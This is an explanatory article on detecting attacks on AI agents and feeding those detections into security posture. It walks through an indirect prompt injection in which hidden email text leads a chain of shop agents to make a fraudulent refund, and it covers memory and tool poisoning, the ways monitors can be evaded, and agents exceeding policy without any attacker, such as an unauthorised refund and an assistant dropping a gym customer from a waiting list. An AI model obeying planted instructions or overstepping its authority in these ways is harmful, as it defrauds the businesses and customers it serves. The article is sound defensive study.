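# Detecting attacks on AI agents as they run, and using the detections to update security posture

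## What runtime detection and posture management do for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as an email account, a database or a command line. Agents act after reading text from outside sources, so someone who controls part of that text can sometimes steer what they do. Organisations that run agents have two main defences, runtime detection and posture management. Runtime detection means recognising an attack from an agent's inputs or behaviour while the agent is running. Posture management mostly happens beforehand. A security team keeps an inventory of its agents, rates how exposed each one is to attack, and reduces that exposure where it can. This exposure, called the agent's posture, depends on its permissions, tools, data access, connections and safeguards. Each practice can inform the other. For example, a team that detects an attack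 can then restrict what the agent is allowed to do.

### The agent loop

The US standards institute NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's work loop into six steps. The model receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It may fetch documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. It then produces a tool call, a single request to use a tool, with its parameters. The surrounding software executes the call. The result goes back into the model's context, the running text the model works from, and the loop resumes at the fetching step.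 A trace is the ordered record of what the agent read, reasoned, called and received during one task.

Text from a web page or email that the agent reads enters the same context as the developer's instructions. Separators mark off the parts, but Wang and colleagues explain that the model still processes the whole context as one sequence. Text from a tool can imitate the developer's text or draw the model's attention away from it.

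Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never treats data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models can't be fixed this way, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, without separating instructions from data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges, and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. This is an expert's judgement about current models, not a proof.

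Even if a model could tell where every sentence came from, a second difficulty would remain, because agents often have to act on what they read. Wang and colleagues use the term "context-dependent tasks" for work in which the agent has authority to choose its next action based on what it finds along the way. For example, ignoring every request in a customer's email would keep a customer-service agent quite safe but prevent it from doing its job.

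### Four ways to attack a shop

Suppose an online shop runs three agents. The support agent reads customers' email, looks up orders and drafts replies. The coordinator agent assigns work to other agents. The billing agent can issue refunds. The support agent has no refund tool, so when a customer wants a refund, it can only hand a task to the coordinator.

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an agent reads, to make the agent act for the attacker. It is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the agent's input, and indirect when they arrive in a document, a web page or a tool's output. For the shop, the obvious indirect route is an email. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, defines direct injection more broadly in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, including cases where a user changes the model's behaviour by accident.

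Attackers can also reach agents through a poisoned tool. If the shop installs a parcel-tracking tool from an outside supplier, and someone has tampered with the tool or its description, every agent that uses it reads the attacker's text. Poisoned memory takes longer to cause harm. Some agents keep notes between tasks, and an email in March might get the support agent to save a note that refunds for a certain customer need no approval. The agent then issues the refund in April, after an email that contains nothing malicious. The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of the main risks to agents, gives memory poisoning its own entry because it changes behaviour long after the first contact. This delay makes monitoring harder, because the cause and the damage are in different traces.

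An attacker who steals an agent's credentials doesn't need to plant text for the agent to read. An agent accesses other systems through an account or key, called its agent identity. Patel (2026) points out in *AI Agent Posture Management* that many agents run continuously on service accounts and keys that ordinary identity reviews miss. A thief with the billing agent's key could call the refund system directly, and the call would appear only in the refund system's log, not in the agent's trace.

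### One attack, call by call

The indirect injection against the shop could run like this:

1. The support agent calls its email tool and receives a message about a late parcel. Below the signature, in white letters on a white background, is one more line: the shop owes this customer $480 on order 7731, a manager has approved it, and billing should pay it into a new bank account.
2. The support agent looks up order 7731. The database returns a $40 order, delivered on time.
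3. The support agent sends the coordinator a task: refund $480 on order 7731 to the account given, approval already obtained.
4. The coordinator calls its assignment tool and passes the task to the billing agent.
5. The billing agent calls the refund tool with the order number, the amount and the account. The money leaves.

Each of these calls is within the permissions of the agent that makes it. The origin of the request is lost after the third call, so the coordinator receives a task from another of the shop's own agents with no sign that the wording came from a stranger. Verifying the sender wouldn't help, because the support agent did send the task. (Forged messages between agents are a separate entry on the agentic list.) *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate, the American agency CISA and four other partners, warns that compromised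 behaviour in one component of such a chain can spread through the later steps and affect the entire system.

Posture management could have found the weakness a month earlier, without waiting for an attack. A reviewer who traces the connections between agents would see that text from any stranger can reach the support agent, then the coordinator, then the billing agent, which handles money. Reviewing the support agent alone would reveal little cause for concern. Several products try to automate this tracing, and Microsoft treats coordinator agents as a special concern because a compromise there reaches every agent below.

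The shop could close the path with a rule that David C relays from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger can't order a refund, so a chain that begins with a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Applied strictly, the rule would end automatic refunds, which may be why the shop wanted agents. More likely, the shop will keep the path, add a limit or two, and accept some exposure.

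Runtime detection has to cover what is left. In the example, a filter on the first call might find the white text. A check on the third could compare the $480 request with the $40 order, and a check on the fifth could flag a bank account that this customer has never used. An inline check must finish before the agent can take its next action, so it can stop the payment. Offline detection works from logs after the action, so it can only report the $480 payment once it has been made.

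Posture management and runtime detection fail in different ways. The posture finding is correct whether or not an attack is happening, but it doesn't identify the one bad email. Because the detector has to evaluate each email and refund quickly and on partial evidence, it will sometimes block an honest customer or let a thief through.

Incident records give modest support for starting with permissions. In OWASP's 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models, "excessive agency", meaning more tools, permissions or autonomy than the job needs, rose from sixth place to third. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity names it as the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly. Prompt injection ranks first for the third year running, but it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts, according to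 Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection or if victims failed to notice it.

### Where AI-SPM comes from

Posture management predates AI agents. It comes from cloud computing, where companies rent servers and storage and sometimes misconfigure them, for example by leaving a database open to the internet. Cloud security posture management, or CSPM, compares a company's cloud environment with a set of good practices and known risks, according to TechTarget's *cloud security posture management (CSPM)*. TechTarget credits the research firm Gartner with the term. The CyberWire is slightly less certain because the research is behind a paywall, but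 it points to a 2019 Gartner paper. Security Boulevard's *What is Cloud Security Posture Management (CSPM)* (May 2019) gives an earlier name, Cloud Infrastructure Security Posture Assessment.

AI security posture management (AI-SPM) dates back to at least 16 November 2023, when the cloud security company Wiz announced its product (SiliconANGLE, *Wiz adds AI security to its cloud protection line*, 2023). The main worry then was "shadow AI", meaning AI services that staff had set up without telling the security team. Wiz offered an inventory of AI services and software, checks for wrong settings, protection for training data, and maps of the routes an attacker might take. Its examples of wrong settings were a model endpoint without encryption and a notebook with a public internet address. Both are cloud security problems that involve an AI service, and the examples did not include an agent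 that reads strangers' email and can trigger a refund.

Vendors have since applied the label to quite different work. Palo Alto Networks' *AI-SPM Update* added a dedicated inventory of deployed agents. Patel's article, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, centres agent posture management on what data an agent can access, what data it actually uses, and whether its behaviour still fits policy. He counts anomaly detection as part of posture management, which largely removes the distinction between posture management and runtime detection.

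Rozen (2026), in *What Is AI-SPM?*, explains the confusion most clearly. He finds that the name covers three kinds of work. The first tracks which models and other components are running and where they came from. The second covers identity and access, or what each agent can reach. The third covers behaviour, or what each agent actually does. For the shop, the first would list the three agents and their models, the second would find the path from email to refunds, and the third would show that the billing agent had begun paying accounts it had never paid before. Rozen gives the example of an agent with write access to a whole production database. An agent that uses this access to write to only two tables carries a different risk from one that writes to six, but a permissions scan produces the same finding for both.

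Rozen also believes that most teams in the early stages have their largest gap in monitoring agents' behaviour. He runs ARMO, which sells sensors for this, so his view deserves some skepticism. The sorting is still useful because a buyer cannot tell from the label "AI-SPM" whether a product inspects settings, permissions or behaviour. Only a product that observes behaviour can supply the data needed for runtime detection.

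### From a detection to a changed posture

Joining the two practices gives a loop of five steps: record, detect, respond, revise the risk rating, and change permissions or rules.

Recording comes first because every later step depends on it. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output along with its tool use. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right, and the failures can expose the attack in its early stages. In the shop, a refund request last week for an order that doesn't exist may have been the thief testing an attack.

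Detection then compares the record with what is normal or permitted. Here the refund is twelve times the value of the order and goes to an unknown account. The response can range from holding the refund until a person has looked at it, to stopping the task, to switching the agent off. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate advised organisations to have live monitoring, alerts for anomalous behaviour and a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

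The fourth step treats the alert as evidence about the agents as well as the email, whereas many incident procedures could stop once the $480 was safe. The support agent passed along a stranger's instruction as though the shop had approved it, so its risk rating should rise. The coordinator and the billing agent acted on what it passed along, so their ratings may need to change too. Patel asks security teams to update each agent's risk profile continuously as the agent evolves, based on the data it actually accesses and how much it can do on its own.

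The fifth step is to make a change based on the new rating. The shop could block emails that contain the thief's exact phrases, but David C is wary of this approach because an attack can be reworded in endless ways. Or the shop could let the refund tool pay only to the original payment card, and never more than the order's value. Ordinary software outside the model enforces that rule, so rewording an email can't get around it. The rule would have stopped this theft and would also stop versions of it that nobody has written yet, though a thief who had paid with a stolen card might still profit from a refund within the limits. The OWASP project took over an Agent Control Standard in 2026 to extend its guidance towards this kind of enforcement while agents run.

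False alarms also affect posture updates. If the $480 was a genuine correction for a double charge on a large order, the shop has delayed an honest customer, raised the ratings of three agents that did nothing wrong, and perhaps taken away a permission they need.

### Hijacked, or merely out of scope

Agents can also exceed what the shop authorised without an attacker. For example, a furious customer complains about a parcel that really was late. The shop's policy is to give store credit for late parcels, but the support agent has instructions to resolve complaints, and it asks for a full refund of $40. The coordinator passes the task to the billing agent, which pays the refund.

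NIST's list of risks separates these cases. It puts attacks through hostile data, such as indirect prompt injection, in one group and harm from "uncompromised models" in another, for instance when a model completes its task as literally stated but in a way nobody intended. Sotiropoulos and colleagues likewise list "rogue agents" separately from hijacked goals. In a mild real case that the Australian Signals Directorate described in August 2026, an assistant removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get its user a class.

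The same monitoring has to catch both, and some kinds of monitoring can't. A filter that searches incoming email for planted instructions will find nothing in the furious customer's message, because it contains none. A check that compares the refund with the shop's policy catches both the thief's $480 and the unauthorised $40, because it doesn't depend on why the agent made the request.

Once the refund is on hold, the security team still needs to know why the agent attempted it, because the response depends on the cause. If the agent was hijacked, the team should search the other mailboxes for the same hidden line, which may be in many more emails, and treat anything else the support agent did after reading it as suspect. If the agent overstepped, there is no email to quarantine, and the team should fix the agent's instructions or limits. The team needs the part of the trace that records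 what the agent read to tell the two apart, but even that may not be enough. A customer who writes "refund me in full today" has given a kind of instruction, and whether the agent should follow it depends on a refund policy that isn't in the email.

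## What a monitor can and cannot decide in principle

Every check on the shop's refunds compares what an agent does with some rule. Long before AI agents existed, computer scientists worked out which rules a monitoring program can enforce. Their results also apply to AI agents because they depend on very few assumptions about the monitored program.

### Rules that a stop-only monitor can enforce

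In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has the run so far, meaning the sequence of steps up to now. It has no information about future steps, or about what the program would have done with other inputs. Schneider proved that any rule it can enforce must meet three conditions:

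- The rule applies to each run separately. Formally, there is a test p on single runs, and a system complies when p(σ) is true for every run σ it can produce. The monitor only ever has one run in front of it.
- Nothing later can repair a violation. If p(τ) is false for the run so far, τ, then p(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. Otherwise the monitor would have to let a bad run continue in the hope of a repair, and the program might stop first.
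- Every violation appears after finitely many steps. If p(σ) is false, then p is already false for some opening stretch of σ, which gives the monitor a definite point at which to halt the program.

A rule that meets all three is a safety property, which means that some specified bad thing never happens. One example is "The billing agent never refunds more than the order's value." The rule "A confirmation email follows every refund" is not a safety property, because a run that has just paid a refund breaks it only until the email is sent. Halting the agent before it pays would block proper refunds, and letting it pay risks the email never being sent. The shop could instead forbid any refund until the confirmation has been sent. That rule is a safety property, but some customers would get a confirmation for a refund that then fails.

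A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties by halting the agent. One example is "No customer waits more than 24 hours for an answer", because time keeps passing after the support agent is halted. Schneider makes this point about time limits on access to a shared resource.

Offline detection has more room here. Once a task is over, a program reading the log can check whether an email followed the refund.

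Schneider writes safety properties as security automata. An automaton of this kind has a set of states, a starting state, and moves from state to state that depend on the program's next step. If the current state has no move for that step, the monitor halts the program. His first example forbids sending messages after reading a file. A version for agents, with "no outgoing email after reading a confidential file" as the rule, has two states:

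```
start --> [ NOT READ ] -- reads confidential file --> [ READ ]
            |    ^                                    |    ^
            +----+                                    +----+
        any other step                       any step except

outgoing email
```

The READ state has no arrow for outgoing email, so the monitor halts the agent if it tries to send one. The monitor only needs to remember whether the agent has read the file. As with the cap on refunds, rewording an injection does not help an attacker.

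The guarantee depends on how well the monitor's definition of "outgoing email" covers what the shop is worried about. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule's author has to find them all. An agent with a command line can upload a file with a short script, and a web request can carry stolen data in its address. The monitor must also intercept every relevant step and run where the agent can't alter it.

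### Holding steps back

Halting the agent is a crude response. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also suppress a single step or insert one of their own. How much these extra abilities help depends on what counts as enforcing a rule.

Under precise enforcement, the monitor must let each step of a compliant run through before it considers the next. If the program can take its steps in any order, an edit automaton can then enforce safety properties and nothing else, just like a monitor that can only halt. Effective enforcement drops this timing requirement and requires only that a compliant run have an equivalent outcome. Under effective enforcement, an edit automaton can enforce any computable rule on finite single runs. It holds back every step until the run so far complies with the rule, then releases the held steps. If the run never complies again,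 those steps never take effect. The shop could enforce its original confirmation rule this way, holding the $40 payment until the email is ready and then releasing both.

However, agents can't always wait. The support agent has to learn what order 7731 was worth before it can choose its next step, so a monitor can't hold back the database lookup. Ligatti and colleagues say that precise enforcement is often the right standard for programs that need an answer from one action before continuing, and most tool calls that fetch information provide such an answer. Holding actions back therefore suits payments, deletions and outgoing messages, where the agent can often continue once it is told that the action is pending.

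### Why tracking data goes wrong in both directions

The shop wants to keep confidential information from getting out, and the automaton above only approximates that goal. If the support agent reads a supplier's price list and then tells a customer that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, the agent leaks nothing, but the automaton still halts it.

A monitor that sees only one run at a time cannot exactly enforce noninterference, the requirement that the commands of users with high clearance make no difference to what users with low clearance observe. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains that whether a run meets this requirement depends on another run, the one with the secret commands removed. Noninterference is therefore a hyperproperty, the paper's term for a condition on a system's whole set of runs. For example, a program that picks at random between printing 0, printing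 1 and printing a secret bit has the same possible outputs whatever the secret is, whereas a program that always prints the secret bit leaks it. A single run that prints 1 could have come from either program.

The shop has the same problem when the support agent writes to a customer, "We can't go below $30." The agent may have worked this out from the supplier's price, or it may write $30 to everyone. To find out, someone would have to run the task again with a different price list. Schneider's limits would no longer apply, because the monitor could compare two runs, but the second run takes extra computing. Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so different replies wouldn't prove that the price list made the difference.

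Practical systems label data, for example by marking a price list as confidential, and pass the label on to anything derived from it. In a language model, anything in the context may affect anything the model writes afterwards, so a cautious system labels every later output as confidential and blocks harmless replies. A more lenient system might label only text that repeats the price list word for word, but it would miss a paraphrase.

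*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) notes that tracing information flow exactly is NP-complete. Nobody has an efficient method for every case, so systems use conservative estimates. Each wrong estimate makes something unavailable that should have been available, and over time the system drifts towards sharing nothing. An agent that reads a lot in one task would drift that way quickly.

### Cohen's argument about viruses

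Cohen's paper proves that no program can always tell correctly whether another program is a virus. He defines a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose a detector, D, always reports correctly whether a program is a virus. An attacker can then write a program that runs D on itself. If D reports a virus, the program does nothing, and if D reports no virus, it infects other programs. D is wrong either way, so no such detector can exist.

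*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, by Evans, reaches the same conclusion from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Evans takes an arbitrary program, redirects its file changes to a throwaway copy so that it can't infect anything, and adds an infection step at the end. The result is a virus if and only if the original program stops, so a perfect virus detector would do what Turing proved impossible. Evans adds that similar arguments work for any interesting kind of program behaviour, malicious or not.

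No scanner can correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless, which matters directly for agents that download or write code. In their review of such results, Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list detecting trigger-based behaviour as one of the undecidable problems.

The theorem rules out a detector that is right about every program, but not one that is right about most. Cohen notes that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it, and for any particular scheme, some virus can get past it. He considers accepting both false alarms and misses to catch a large number of viruses. The theorem also doesn't affect the email automaton, which doesn't have to predict whether a program will send an email because it halts the program when it tries. Evans points out that real computers have finite memory, so the question has an answer in theory, but computing it would take an astronomical number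 of steps.

Cohen's result doesn't strictly cover prompt injection, because an email to the support agent is not a program in his sense. His remarks on data come closer. He saw no fundamental distinction between data and programs, because "information only has meaning in its interpretation", and David C made a similar argument about language models 38 years later. Cohen's example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a runnable form. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is doing its job but fits his definition of a virus, and only the input determines whether that action is an attack. He concluded that perfect detection by behaviour is impossible too. Similarly, when the refund tool pays $40, whether that is good service or theft depends on what led to it.

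### Signatures, profiles and specifications

Since perfect detection isn't available, what matters is which attacks each imperfect method will miss, and new attacks above all.

Signature detection searches for features of known attacks. One of Cohen's sample viruses has 1234567 as its first line, so a scanner can block any program that begins with that line. The scanner catches every exact copy but misses a version whose first line is 123456. A signature can catch a novel attack only if the attacker reuses a feature of a known one, such as the bank account from an earlier theft.

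Anomaly detection starts from normal behaviour instead. Denning (1987) proposed a model based on the hypothesis that security violations show up as abnormal patterns of use in a system's audit records. The model keeps statistical profiles of how each subject, such as a user, uses each object, such as a file, and has rules for detecting departures from them. It needs no description of any particular intrusion, so it can catch a novel attack if the attack looks unusual in something the profile measures. It cannot detect an attack that stays within the profile. Cohen also noticed that attackers who know the threshold for an alert can keep a virus below it.

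In specification-based detection, someone writes down what the program may do, and the monitor reports violations. Schneider's automata are one example. These specifications catch even a new attack if it requires a forbidden step. The shop's cap on refunds stops the $480 theft but misses an undeserved $40 refund, and any specification misses harmful actions that its author didn't think to forbid.

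### Learning what is normal

*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) gives reasons to doubt that anomaly detection is the right choice for finding attacks on computer networks that nobody has described. Despite extensive research, network operators rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions, and the paper argues that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks at which machine learning succeeds.

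Machine-learning systems are better at recognising things similar to their training examples than at picking out what is new. A spam filter, for instance, learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, so it can classify a new message by which group it resembles. An anomaly detector learns only from examples of ordinary activity and has to treat anything unfamiliar as suspicious, which works badly unless the examples cover nearly everything ordinary. Sommer and Paxson also point to the serious consequences of errors, the diversity of network traffic, and a "semantic gap" between noticing something odd and knowing what it means. A Stanford University lecture that cites their paper recommends narrowing a system's scope and preferring classification to outlier detection. It also suggests using machine learning to find informative features, then building detectors that use those features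 without machine learning.

The diversity problem is probably worse for a general-purpose agent. In *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji found that short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, distinguished normal from abnormal behaviour in several common Unix programs. They collected normal behaviour partly by exercising as many of a program's ordinary uses as possible, which is feasible when the program has a fixed set of functions. An assistant that books flights on Monday and repairs a spreadsheet on Tuesday has no fixed set of uses to exercise, and when it calls a tool for the first time, the most likely explanation is a new task. This objection to profiling is much weaker for the billing agent, which has one tool and a few ways to use it.

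Agents also give a detector a statement of the task, which network traffic usually lacks. A flight booking is suspicious in a run that began with a request to sort invoices, even if the agent books flights every day. A detector built on a language model also isn't limited to what it learns from one system's past activity. It may recognise a new kind of fraud from general knowledge of how fraud works. This weakens the 2010 argument somewhat, but only tests on unfamiliar attacks can show by how much.

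### Permitted actions in a plausible order

Suppose a customer writes to tell the shop that a parcel arrived empty. The support agent looks up the order, finds a $40 purchase marked as delivered, and sends the coordinator a refund request. The billing agent returns $40 to the original card. Every call is within the rules, and the shop handles several such claims a week.

If the email contained a hidden line telling the support agent to believe the claim, a monitor that records only tool calls would have no record of that line. A monitor that also records what the agent read would have it and might flag it. But a thief doesn't need a hidden line. A thief and an honest customer can send the same email about the same kind of order, and the agents will read the same text, make the same calls and get the same results. Any fixed test on the run will therefore give the same verdict on both. The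 shop must either refuse the honest customer or pay the thief, and a better detector won't help if it works from the same record. Ligatti and colleagues list among the limits of their theory that a monitor may fail to enforce a policy that depends on facts outside the run.

The shop can give the monitor a fuller record. If the monitor treats a whole year of refunds as one long run, then "no customer gets more than one refund for an empty parcel" becomes a safety property that a small automaton can enforce. The rule would stop a thief who keeps using the same account, but it would also deny a second refund to an honest customer who received two empty parcels. The shop could also have the support agent get the parcel's shipping weight from the courier before asking for a refund. This would expose some false claims, but only for parcels that the courier had weighed.

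## How much one alert should change the risk estimate for an agent and its neighbours

Legitimate activity can look the same as an attack to a monitor, so an alert makes an attack more likely but doesn't prove one. How much more likely depends on the detector's error rates and on how common attacks were before the alert. People tend to forget the second factor, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out what this means for detecting break-ins on computer systems, and the same arithmetic applies to AI agents.

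### What one alert is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alert is real. Let b be the base rate (the share of sessions under attack), d the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate:

```
P(attack | alert) = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)
```

The top line is the share of all sessions that are attacks and set off the detector. The bottom line is the share that set it off for any reason.

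Suppose a large retailer runs the same three agents as the shop and handles 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of them under attack. Its detector catches 90% of attacks, so it raises 9 true alerts a day. The other 99,990 sessions are harmless, and the false alerts come from them:

| False positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
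| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

Reducing false positives raises the share of real alerts much more than catching more attacks does. At a 1% false positive rate, catching all 10 attacks would raise that share from 0.9% to 1.0%, whereas cutting false positives tenfold would raise it to 8%. Axelsson's own example was a site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions that touched ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion there would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

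An alert from the 1% detector still raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 110. That could justify saving the full trace or running a slower check, but not calling a person a thousand times a day. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he turned to studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He concluded that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. By that standard, operators would probably lose faith in even the 47% detector. An analyst could easily read its 19 alerts a day, but Axelsson thought a low share of real alarms would teach people to ignore them even when they had time to investigate every one.

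### Error rates measured on agents

Published tests of agent monitors mostly use far more attacks than a retailer would see. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They also calculated how their own detectors would perform at lower attack rates. One detector scored 0.879 on a common measure, the chance of ranking a random attack above a random harmless case. It caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless traces. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 7.6% of its alerts would be real. If 0.1% were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts would be real.

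*StepShield* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a language model that judges whether an agent has gone rogue. The judge caught 95.4% of rogue agents with a 5.6% false positive rate. Rogue cases made up 8.1% of the test set, a base rate described as realistic in the paper. About 60% of the judge's alerts would be real at that rate, but only about 0.2% would be at the retailer's 0.01%. Without an attack rate, a vendor's accuracy figure doesn't show what share of alerts would be real.

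Small test sets also can't show that a detector is good enough. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained raised no false alerts on 825 harmless traces, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, which would mean 400 false alerts a day for the retailer. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless traces with no false alerts.

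It also matters whether the false-alert rate is measured per tool call or per session. If a session contains 20 tool calls and the detector wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless calls, about 0.2% of harmless sessions will trigger a false alert, assuming the errors are independent. The retailer would then get 200 false alerts a day, and only 4% of alerts would be real.

Checking fewer sessions can improve these odds without a better detector. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. If 1,000 of the retailer's sessions involve a refund request and all 10 attacks are among them, the base rate in that group is 1%, and 48% of the alerts from the detector with a 1% false positive rate would be real. But nobody would then check the other 99,000 sessions, where an attacker might be trying to steal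 customer data. Refund sessions may also be harder to judge. The detector with the 0.879 score flagged 12% of ordinary harmless traces but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless cases built to be difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, that difference alone lowers the share of alerts that are real from 11.7% to 3.9%.

### Attack graphs

Suppose the retailer has the 0.01% detector and it flags a session at the support agent. There is now a 47% chance that someone has hijacked the agent in that session. The coordinator may have received a task from the support agent, so the coordinator's risk estimate should rise too.

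Security researchers represent such connections with attack graphs. Each node is something an attacker might achieve, such as control of a server, and each arrow is a step from one to the next. *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, by Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, adds probabilities to these graphs. An administrator first estimates how likely an attacker is to appear at each entry point. The paper then derives each step's chance of success from CVSS, a public scoring system for software flaws.

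Where several arrows meet, their probabilities multiply if the attacker must complete all the steps. If any one step is enough, the chance of success is 1 minus the chance that every step fails. For example, an attacker might reach the billing agent through a hijacked coordinator, with a 50% chance of success, or through a poisoned tool, with a 20% chance. With both routes open, the combined chance is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 60%.

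The graph can also be used to update the risk estimates for earlier steps in an attack. In one example from Poolsappasit and colleagues, an attacker can take over a file server through either of two flaws, and the chance that the attacker has exploited the one in its remote-login software is 49%. When the administrator learns that someone has taken over the server, that chance rises to 81%, because exploiting the flaw would help explain the takeover. Likewise, signs of trouble at the retailer's coordinator should raise the estimated chance that the support agent has been hijacked.

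Their method treats each detected incident as certain, which would raise the retailer's 47% to 100%. Avoiding this requires a separate node for the alert, connected to the hijack node by the detector's error rates. *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* (2026), which applies attack graphs to networks of agents that track a target, separates the two. However, its monitors can miss an attack but never raise a false alarm, so an alert still makes the attack certain.

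### Passing the alert along

Assume that a hijack of the support agent has a 30% chance of passing to the coordinator, and that a hijack of the coordinator has a 50% chance of passing to the billing agent. Both numbers are invented. The estimates after one alert are:

- Support agent: 47%
- Coordinator: 0.47 × 0.30 = 14%
- Billing agent: 0.47 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 7%

This calculation assumes that the coordinator can be hijacked only through the support agent, and the billing agent only through the coordinator. It also assumes that once the coordinator's state is known, the support agent's state provides no further information about the billing agent. Finally, it assumes that an attack is equally likely to pass from one agent to the next whether the detector catches or misses it. This last assumption is doubtful, since an email written to get past a filter may also be better at getting past the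 coordinator.

Now suppose the coordinator has its own detector, which catches 90% of hijacks and has a 1% false positive rate. (These rates are invented too.) On its own, this detector would be nearly useless to the retailer, because fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real. But after the first alert, the coordinator's chance of being hijacked is 14%, so an alert from its own detector is now much more likely to be real. The chance that the coordinator is hijacked and flagged is 0.141 × 0.9, or 0.127. The chance that it is clean and flagged is 0.859 × 0.01, or 0.009. If the coordinator is flagged, the chance that it has been hijacked is therefore 94%.

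| Evidence | Support agent | Coordinator | Billing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.01% | 0.003% | 0.0015% |
| Alert at the support agent | 47% | 14% | 7% |
| Alerts at both | 96% | 94% | 47% |
| Alert at the support agent, none at the coordinator | 39% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The risk estimate for the support agent rises to 96% because we assume the coordinator could have been hijacked only through that agent. The estimate for the billing agent is half the coordinator's.

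The last row shows that the absence of an alert is also evidence. If the coordinator handles the task and its detector raises no alert, the billing agent's risk falls from 7% to below 1%. That drop depends on the 90% detection rate being accurate, and Axelsson notes that detection rates fell sharply in a major US evaluation when the attacks were new to the detectors. If the coordinator's detector catches only 20% of some new kind of attack, the absence of an alert should lower the billing agent's risk only from 7% to 6%. A retailer that kept using the 90% figure would underestimate its risk most for unfamiliar attacks.

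Real connections between agents also form loops, such as when the coordinator sends results back to the support agent, but Bayesian graphs can't contain loops. Poolsappasit and colleagues drop them because an attacker gains nothing by compromising the same machine twice. This argument is weaker for agents, since a hijack can end with the session and a reply from the coordinator might start it again. In the target-tracking model, each agent's state depends on the state of the network one time step earlier, so a loop becomes a chain of steps. The calculation grows quickly with the number of agents. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, by Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, proposes efficient algorithms for it.

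### How long an alert should count

An alert should count less as it ages, and how quickly depends on how long a hijack can last. Instructions that exist only in an agent's context disappear when the session ends, but a poisoned note stays until someone deletes it, and a stolen key works until someone replaces it.

A simple way to lower the risk estimate over time is to estimate what share of hijacks end each day. If half do, the support agent's 47% falls to about 24% after one day and 6% after three, without new evidence. It should eventually settle at the base rate of 0.01%, since new attacks keep arriving. If an analyst finds that the alert was false, the retailer should immediately remove its effect on the estimates for the agent and its neighbours.

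If an alert's weight decays quickly, an attacker has a reason to wait. When a malicious email plants a note in the agent's memory, the alert about that email may have lost nearly all its weight by the time the agent acts on the note. The retailer could let the alert decay quickly for the session but slowly for anything the session wrote to memory.

### Choosing a response

The retailer can use the estimate for each agent to decide whether to respond. A response is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the agent is hijacked, L is the loss the response would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of interrupting work.

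Suppose a hijacked billing agent would pay out $50,000 before anyone noticed. Halting the agent prevents all of that loss but costs $6,000 in delayed refunds and staff time. Holding only large refunds for a person to review costs $400 and prevents $30,000 of it. (These figures are invented as well.)

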